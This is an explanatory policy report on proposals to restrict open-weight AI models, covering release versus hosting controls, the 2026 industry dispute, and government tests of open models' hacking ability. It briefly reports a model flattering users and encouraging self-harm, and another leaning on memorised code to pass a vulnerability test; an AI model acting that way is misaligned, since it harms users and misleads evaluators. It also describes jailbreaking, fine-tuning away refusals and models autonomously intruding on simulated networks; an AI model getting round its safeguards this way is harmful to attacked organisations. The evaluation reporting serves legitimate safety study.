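# Should governments restrict open-weight AI models? The policy case and the cyber misuse arguments

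## What is an open-weight model, and what could a government restrict?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download the weights, change them and run the model on their own machines. Examples include Llama, from the American company Meta, and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude is a closed model. Its developer, Anthropic, keeps the weights private, and people use the model through an app or an online interface.

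Governments have weighed restrictions on open-weight models since at least 2023, when the White House ordered a study of their risks and benefits. Much of the worry concerns cyberattacks. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help someone break into a hospital's network, and once the weights are public, neither the developer nor a government can recall them. But companies, universities and network defenders use the same models because they are cheap, adaptable and private. The dispute intensified in July 2026 after the debut of Kimi K3, which approached the performance of leading US models at a fraction of the cost, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

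### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations, and a large model has billions of them. The developer sets them by running the model on many examples and adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the computing cost of training Meta's Llama 2 series at around $6 million, and frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given date) have grown considerably since. Someone with a copy of the weights does not have to pay to train the model.

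Only the company that offers a closed model has a copy of it. Users send requests to the company's servers and receive answers. Programmers can connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), but they too only send inputs and receive outputs.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights and what others need to run them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) gives a strict definition that requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units the model reads), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Developers usually keep the training data and training code private.

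A fully open-source model comes with more than its weights. The Open Source Initiative, a body that decides which software licences count as open source, sets the requirements in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the complete training code, and a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, though not necessarily all of the raw data. Llama does not meet these requirements, as the technology site The Decoder pointed out, because Meta keeps the training data private and places restrictions on the model.

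People often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. The difference hardly matters for control, because a model can't be recalled once its weights are published. It matters more for scrutiny, because a researcher who wants to know whether a model's bias came from its training data has to see the data, which an open-weight release may not include.

Some arrangements fall between open and closed release. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in its 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, described developers giving weights only to vetted researchers, or releasing a model in stages so that they can find problems before widening access. But limits on access to weights are easily broken. Meta restricted who could obtain its first LLaMA model in 2023, and the weights leaked.

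### What a developer can do as host, and what ends at release

Suppose someone asks a closed model to write a program that probes a company's network for weak points. The request comes from an account, so the developer can know who is asking and demand proof of identity. A filter can check the request before it reaches the model, the model may refuse because the developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, and another filter can check the answer before the user sees it. The developer can also keep a log. If the same account sends two hundred such requests overnight, the developer can slow it down, investigate, and ban it. Later, the developer can retrain the model or tighten the filters for every user at once, or withdraw the model altogether.

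These safeguards don't work perfectly. Users find phrasings that get past refusals and filters, a practice known as jailbreaking. CBS News writes in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", then banned and reported the accounts. The misuse had already happened, but hosting the model allowed Anthropic to notice it and act.

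Now suppose the developer publishes the weights, and the same person downloads them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that the developer loses every one of these powers over that copy, and going through them one at a time mostly bears this out:

- Seeing requests ends at once, because they never leave the user's machine. Account bans and limits on the number of requests end with it, as there is no account.
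- Filters can accompany the weights, but the user decides whether to switch them on.
- Trained refusals do survive the download, since they are part of the weights. The user can remove them with further training, and how hard developers can make that is a research question in its own right.
- Updates become optional. A developer can publish a corrected version, but as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a fix works only if the people running the model choose to adopt it.
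- Withdrawal stops new downloads from the developer's own page and does nothing about existing copies.

Licence terms remain too, for what they are worth. A developer can forbid criminal use in the licence, and a criminal can ignore it.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

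Toh and Jain identify a further consequence for any rule that relies on testing. A safety test examines one set of weights, but after release other people alter the weights, share the altered versions, and alter them again. Nobody has to test those versions before someone uses them.

### Fine-tuning, distillation and self-hosting

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, or a university on a language that the original developer neglected. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. Much of the value of open weights comes from this, as does much of the concern about them, because fine-tuning can also stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning through an API, but they run the process themselves,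 can inspect the examples, and can shut off a customer who abuses it.

Distillation means training a small model to imitate a large number of answers collected from a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models. It requires no access to the stronger model's weights, so an outsider can distil a closed model by sending it many questions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a July 2026 post on open-weight models that Chinese developers do this on an industrial scale and so build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow. Although the two often come up together, distillation is a separate issue from open weights, since a company can distil a rival's model and keep the result closed.

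Self-hosting is running a model on hardware that the user controls. A bank may want this so that customer records stay on its own systems, but it must then do the work that a hosting company would otherwise do. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise firms that self-host to supply their own input filters, output checks, access limits and human oversight, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

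The largest open-weight models need a lot of expensive hardware, so many users reach them through a company that runs them as an online service. This gives the hosting company, not the developer, some control over how the model is used. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between dedicated model hosts, such as Together or Amazon Bedrock, which know which models their customers are using, and general cloud companies that only rent out machines. A dedicated host can filter requests and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model can, and the open-weight model's developer can ask it to do so. But a customer banned by one host can go to another, or download the weights and run the model themselves. This is trivial for a small model that fits on a laptop but takes money and expertise for a very large one, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to concentrate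 among well-resourced actors.

### Dual use, marginal risk and the offence-defence balance

A technology is dual-use if the same capability serves harmless and harmful ends. For example, a web developer might ask a model to look for vulnerabilities (flaws in software that someone could attack) in the code of an online shop's checkout page, in order to fix them. A thief with the same code could ask in the same words, get the same answer, and use it to steal card numbers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this makes misuse hard to identify even for a host who sees every request, since looking for vulnerabilities is not in itself misuse.

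Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. Only this added harm counts towards the case against open weights. If a scammer uses an open-weight model to write a fake password-reset email, the added harm may be small, because scammers wrote such emails long before, a closed chatbot might well write one if asked, and spam filters catch some of them whether a person or a model wrote them. NTIA asks for a comparison with closed models, with other technology such as search engines, and with the open weights already in circulation. The last comparison matters because a rule can prevent only future releases, while nearly all the evidence comes from models that are already out. NTIA also warns against using the existence of one unsafe model to justify releasing another.

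An open release looks much riskier when compared with a closed model whose safeguards hold than with one that anybody can jailbreak. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse and found that six left out some part of the analysis needed to show marginal risk. In their own assessment of automated vulnerability-hunting, they judged that open models added little risk. However, they were assessing much weaker models than those of 2026, and they explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

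The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, and a technology available to both can shift it. The thief attacking the online shop has an advantage because the thief needs only one flaw, while the shop has to find them all. But the shop knows its own systems better and can run the model on new code before the code goes live. The model may leave the shop safer than before if the shop does this every time, but probably not if it takes three months to install a repair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, cautions that work on defensive AI can shift this balance unpredictably, because a tool that finds vulnerabilities for defenders can also find them for attackers.

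### What "restriction" can mean

Governments have many measures to choose from, and these fall on quite different people.

| Measure | What it would require | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on release above a threshold | No publication of weights beyond a set level of capability | Developers within the government's reach |
| Mandatory pre-release testing | Tests for dangerous capabilities before a model goes out | Developers of capable models, whether open, closed or both |
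| Export licences | Permission before weights go abroad | Domestic developers and others who would send weights abroad |
| Bans on using foreign models | No use of models from certain countries or companies | Domestic businesses and other users |
| Procurement bans | No purchase or use of certain models by the state | Government agencies and their suppliers |
| Disclosure duties | Publication of test results, known risks or training details | Developers, and possibly firms that build on their models |
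| Liability | Compensation for harm that a model helped to cause | Developers, hosts or users, depending on where the law puts the fault |
| Duties on sites that host weights | Checks on uploads, or removal of certain models | Sites such as Hugging Face, where people download weights |

The categories overlap in practice. A file on the public internet is available in every country at once, so a developer who needs a licence to export weights effectively needs one to publish them. Governments can also target a company instead of a model. Axios reported that the Trump administration had considered sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distilling American models. Duties on hosting sites don't cover weights distributed by other means. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive a removal order.

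A government that sets a threshold must also choose what to measure. Toh and Jain oppose the public release of frontier models' weights but would leave smaller models open. They suggest using training compute (the amount of calculation that went into a model) only as a rough floor, and deciding the important cases by testing for dangerous capabilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety.

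People who oppose "a ban" may have different rows of the table in mind. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of July 2026, rejects prohibition and also warns against "premature restrictions", which could cover nearly every row. Days later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he opposes forbidding US businesses to use Chinese ones. In the same post, he calls for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

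He does not say what should happen to a model that fails. The developer of a closed model could release it with tighter filters and closer monitoring, but the developer of an open-weight model can rely only on safeguards built into the weights. Tse and colleagues conclude that evaluations should trigger concern at a lower level of capability for open-weight models. Such a testing rule might prevent the release of some open-weight models without naming any category of model, and their developers could fairly call that a ban.

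## Which companies oppose restrictions, which want rules, and what does each stand to gain?

In July 2026, most of the American technology industry publicly opposed restrictions on open-weight models. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that did not join them, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Anthropic denied this. Every company involved had money at stake. Anthropic's main disagreement with the others was over whether the most capable models should have to pass safety tests before release.

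### From Kimi K3 to the start-ups' letter

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to Fortune (2026). Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some US officials were again pushing for curbs on Chinese models, after colleagues had blocked several such plans the year before. One source expected procurement rules, threats of trade restrictions and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models, rather than a formal ban. Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*, citing Politico's anonymous sources, reported that senior officials discussed the issue on 20 July but did not seriously consider an outright ban.

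On 22 July, the Little Tech Association, a new group representing small technology companies, wrote to Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, 179 start-ups backed the letter. They asked the government to let American developers keep using open-weight models from anywhere, including China. The same day, Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling an Anthropic model.

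The start-ups did not ask for a complete absence of rules. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) describes the principles they proposed:

- American developers should be free to publish weights unless the government shows that publication itself creates a material risk, and that narrower safeguards would not be enough.
- Federal agencies could set stricter requirements for models controlled from adversary countries when these run in government systems or critical infrastructure.
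- Hosting a foreign model on American machines, or fine-tuning it, should not be enough to trigger those requirements.
- The government should concentrate on measures it can observe and enforce, because published weights cross borders at almost no cost.

So the start-ups accepted something like a procurement rule, and put the burden of proof for anything broader on the government.

They also argued that their businesses depended on these models. The association cited a survey of founders linked to Y Combinator, a start-up incubator and investor, in which nearly half of the companies that responded ran most of their live operations on open-weight models. Nobody has independently verified the figure, according to Exame. It also covers all open-weight models, so we can't tell from it how many companies would struggle without the Chinese ones. Suhail Doshi, a member of the association and founder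 of the AI infrastructure company Particle, told Politico that losing access would immediately close hundreds of companies, and that this "would be great for Anthropic".

### The industry letter of 24 July

Two days after the start-ups wrote, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" in his first post on X. Microsoft had coordinated that letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

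The signatories make three economic arguments. Open weights widen access, since a hospital or small company can build on an advanced model without training one, and can save expensive frontier models for problems that need them. They increase competition among model developers and among companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. They also give customers control, because a company that runs its own model can keep its data and doesn't have to depend on one supplier.

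The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, partly because they believe defenders need models comparable to attackers'. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and create single points of failure if everyone depends on a few of them.

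The letter contains four requests to policymakers:

1. Give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.
2. Invest in shared datasets and in tools for training and evaluating models.
3. Avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.
4. Deal with unlawful copying of closed models through targeted legal and commercial measures, without sweeping limits on distillation as a technique.

The signatories do not define "premature", and they never mention China, although the dispute was largely about Chinese models. A company could therefore sign the letter and still support a testing rule it considered timely, or a rule against Chinese models in government systems. This probably made it easier for companies with different interests to sign.

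Microsoft and its partners released the first version of the letter with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, the security company CrowdStrike and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reported 77 a few days later. Willison counted 235 by 2 August, and Microsoft put the total at more than 270 the next day.

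On 24 July, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) correctly named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as absent, but such early reports quickly went out of date. Microsoft's later list includes OpenAI and Google, along with Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

### Anthropic's reply

Amodei replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. His argument starts from two dangers. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, then use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This danger exists whether or not the developer publishes the weights, and he suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a Chinese company trains in secret for the army.

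His second worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems and act in ways their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights can add risk here because the developer loses control of the model. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

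He proposes three measures instead:

- **Chips.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. Amodei believes that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.
- **Distillation.** The government should deter distillation on an industrial scale, which he says can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.
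- **Testing.** All sufficiently capable models should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He says that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part.

Amodei also accepts much of the industry letter. He agrees that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", and he supports the same targeted approach to distillation. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is a model that helps someone quickly turn a biological virus into a weapon, when producing a defence would take years. This is a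 serious worry, but the balance could be different for software, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within hours.

The signatories made weaker claims than the ones Amodei rejects. They wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security" and that defenders need comparable models, but not that defenders would gain more than attackers.

The signatories and Amodei disagree more clearly about when a government should act. The signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for harm is riskier with an open-weight model, since an order to withdraw it would come too late. But acting before any harm occurs makes sense only if the tests can predict harm reasonably well. If they can't, a testing rule might block useful models and let dangerous ones through.

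### Why OpenAI and Google signed late

OpenAI at first seemed to side with Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness", but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly and get powerful tools to cyber defenders. OpenAI had not explained how the framework would work.

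The next day, journalists asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about a ban. He said that OpenAI believed in access and that "having more models is a good thing", but he did not directly oppose a ban, according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. OpenAI was not among the first 25 signatories on 24 July, but it and Google signed over the following weekend. Axios reported both signatures but did not give either company's reasons.

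Signing the letter changed OpenAI's position less than it appears, because the company already had an open-weight model and the letter leaves room for a national framework. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may also have feared that the government would decide which models companies can offer. OpenAI had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, a few weeks after the administration effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market over security concerns.

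Google said less in public. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* said the two late signatures left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three companies still depended on. In November, a Reuters story still described executives at OpenAI and Anthropic as sceptical of open-weight models (reproduced by HeadTopics in *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*). OpenAI's signature on the letter is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to a specific testing rule.

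### What each group stands to gain

Some companies belong to several of the groups below. Google, for example, sells closed models and also rents out computing power.

| Group | Position in 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers, such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel | Signed the letter; Nvidia also lobbied for American open-weight models | More organisations running their own models means more buyers for chips |
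| Cloud providers, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google | Signed, Amazon and Google after the first day | They can charge for computing whether a customer runs an open or a closed model |
| Closed-model developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Anthropic opposes a ban and wants mandatory testing; OpenAI signed and wants a national framework; Google signed | They sell access to models, and free alternatives push prices down |
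| Open-model developers, such as Meta, Mistral and Reflection | Signed | A limit on release could stop them from publishing their own models |
| Security vendors, such as CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler | Signed | They can adapt open models for their own products, and fear of AI attacks increases demand for security |
| Start-ups | Want continued access to Chinese models; accept tighter rules for sensitive government use | Cheaper models and less dependence on a few suppliers |
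| Investors, such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Signed; Y Combinator also backed the start-ups' letter | Start-ups in which they invest may grow faster with lower costs |

Nvidia has perhaps the most straightforward interest in open-weight models. Forlini notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, both big customers, want to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips. If thousands of other organisations run open-weight models, they could replace some of that business. Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license technology from the start-up Poolside and hire more than 100 of its engineers to build a competitive open-weight model, according to *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times that cites the Wall Street Journal. By November, Nvidia had also committed more than $100 billion over five years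 to its own data centre and cloud capacity, and it expected a growing share of this to support training open models, according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*.

Nvidia would also lose from one of Amodei's proposals, strict chip controls, which would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI* reported that Huang had described sales of a single type of chip to China as a potential $50 billion market, and Nvidia would lose some of those sales. Cheap open-weight models, by contrast, create demand for Nvidia's chips while putting pressure on Anthropic's prices.

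Microsoft can gain from either kind of model, because its cloud service sells closed models and hosts open ones. Amazon unveiled its first open-weight model around the start of December, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, which relays CNBC's reporting. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint, said open models may increase use of the cloud services and hardware of the companies that release them, but that lasting revenue from this remains uncertain.

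Customers and software companies want lower AI bills. AsiaOne (2026) reported that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir, a defence contractor, had both publicly argued that open models could help customers control their AI costs. Palantir also has a commercial interest in selling open models, since in July it announced a partnership with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for US government agencies. Michele Catasta, the president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices.

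American open-model developers have more mixed interests. They would be hurt by a rule against publishing capable weights, but a rule against Chinese models alone would remove some of their strongest competitors. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, nonetheless warned against curbs on Chinese AI, arguing that they risked concentrating power. Mint's columnist noted that this position also protects Meta's work on open-weight models.

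These positions changed little in the last months of 2026. Huang briefly left his post in November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on the 23rd. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that President Trump and Vice President Vance had intervened partly because they saw him as a protector of American open-weight models. Anthropic still had not joined the letter. It listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, so outside shareholders now have a direct interest in what it can charge for its models.

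### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an established company shapes regulation to protect itself from competitors instead of protecting the public. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, compares it to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, claiming that it was using fear to promote state regulations that hurt start-ups (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). By July 2026, he was applying the argument to open weights, writing on X that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". He said on a podcast that treating Chinese models as stolen property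 would punish American companies that had built on them, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*).

*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes a longer reply that Amodei posted in August. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most capable models. Anthropic's July 2025 transparency proposal, for instance, was aimed at developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and capital, according to PPC Land. Sacks replied that an AI regulator would create long queues for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage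 against China.

The exemptions partly answer the charge, because a ten-person company that trains a small model would not have to pay for tests designed for Anthropic. But if the same company builds its product on a powerful open-weight model, and the next version of that model fails a mandatory test, the company may lose access to the new version and might have to buy from a closed developer such as Anthropic. A testing rule could therefore help Anthropic even if Anthropic proposed it in good faith. AI Central similarly argues that Amodei's other two measures, controls on chips and distillation, help protect the money Anthropic has invested in its models.

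However, Amodei opposes banning American companies from using Chinese models, which would be the most obvious way for Washington to protect Anthropic. Evidence that Anthropic had privately asked for a ban would strengthen Sacks's accusation. An unnamed source told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with ideas for banning open-source models. The source did not identify the labs, so this doesn't confirm the accusation against Anthropic or contradict Amodei's denial.

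### Why an interest does not settle the argument

Nvidia would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models, whether open weights mostly helped defenders or attackers, so its commercial interest is not evidence either way. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to emphasise that nobody can recall published weights, but this is true regardless of who says it. The State of AI calls the signatories "a coalition of interests rather than a disinterested finding", and adds that this does not make their argument wrong.

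A source's interests matter more when its claim is hard for outsiders to check. Doshi, who wants to prevent a ban, predicts that hundreds of companies would close, but there is no published list of them. Anthropic's claims about distillation rest partly on its knowledge of its customers' accounts, which outsiders cannot inspect. It is reasonable to ask for independent evidence before basing a policy on either claim. Amodei's argument that a ban on use by American businesses would not stop foreign criminals requires less trust, because anyone can check the reasoning.

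Some of these statements go against the speakers' own interests. Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese models that might protect his company, and the signatories weaken their own case by admitting that modified weights are difficult to trace or reverse. These statements deserve somewhat more weight than Huang's claim that open models strengthen security or Amodei's support for chip controls. They could still be tactical, because a company may concede a point simply to avoid looking unreasonable.

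Some opponents of restrictions have no product to protect. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, both non-profits, signed the letter. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can study and modify open-weight models more freely than closed ones.

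## How far behind closed models are open-weight models at cyber tasks?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test AI models for dangerous capabilities. AISI's July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. This capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Other testers have since produced similar estimates. It is less clear how well these tests predict real attacks, because many are isolated exercises and the simulated networks used in others usually have no defenders.

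### How testers measure cyber capability

The simplest tests are isolated hacking problems. For example, a model might have to break into a small, flawed program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, which makes the result easy to score. CTF-Archive, one of the benchmarks in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), contains 285 of these problems. They leave out most of the work around a break-in, because someone has already picked the target and made sure a solution exists, and the model doesn't have to decide what to do once it is inside.

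Other tests use vulnerabilities in real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for each stage it reaches, and the last stage is running arbitrary code on the target. Since the model starts with a known flaw, ExploitBench does not measure whether it can find one.

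Tests of vulnerability discovery do measure this, but the model may already know the code. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to find them. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some of those runs, the memorised code only supported a finding the model had already made. Still, a company's private software won't be in the training data, so a model may do worse on it than on the test.

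The most realistic tests are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model attacks over many steps. AISI's "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, then has to steal credentials, move between machines and extract data. But the range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alert. The designers also built in a route from the first step to the last, which a real network may not have.

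Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that AISI had removed some of these advantages in a harder range called Zero Energy, which had automated protection on its machines and no planted route. Two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range still had no security team to respond. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

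### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI tested two open-weight models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It chose them because each may have been the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released. For each, it looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

The first part of the study used 70 isolated tasks. AISI judged that 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited people with one to three years' experience, 19 suited people with three to ten years', and 8 required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four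 months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part used cyber ranges. On one of them, The Last Ones, each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. So the estimate of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2, and V4-Pro was further behind on the range.

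AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed. But the study has several limits, most of which AISI states itself:

- AISI has fewer ranges than isolated tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one.
- When a model stalls on a range, the result doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost its way in a long plan.
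- AISI did not tune its setup to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.
- Closed models improved sharply in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the study can't predict how soon open-weight models will match that jump.

### Other estimates of the lag

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general capability. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* also gives an October estimate for cyber tasks alone, in which GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

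These two figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind at hacking than in general, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite. CAISI found its cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, later estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind leading US systems at cyber tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Earlier in the year, CAISI (2026) had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind overall.

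| Tester and date | Open-weight model | Capability | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
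| NIST, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. CAISI saw something similar with GLM-5.2, which competed well on public software benchmarks but scored significantly below Opus 4.6 on a private one that CAISI had created. The LessWrong analysis also notes that tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a host that runs a model badly makes it look weaker than it is.

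### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026, updated 12 August) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the final stage, running its own code. The best models reached it on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

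But Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps of the range in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial network access.

The testers switched off the US models' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure the most those models could do. The public gets versions with these safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of the attacks. For a criminal with an ordinary account, the closed models' lead over open-weight ones may therefore be smaller than the scores suggest.

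Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two days after that update. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of the improvement came from post-training, in which a developer trains a finished base model for particular skills. Cyber capability can evidently rise substantially in two months without a new base model.

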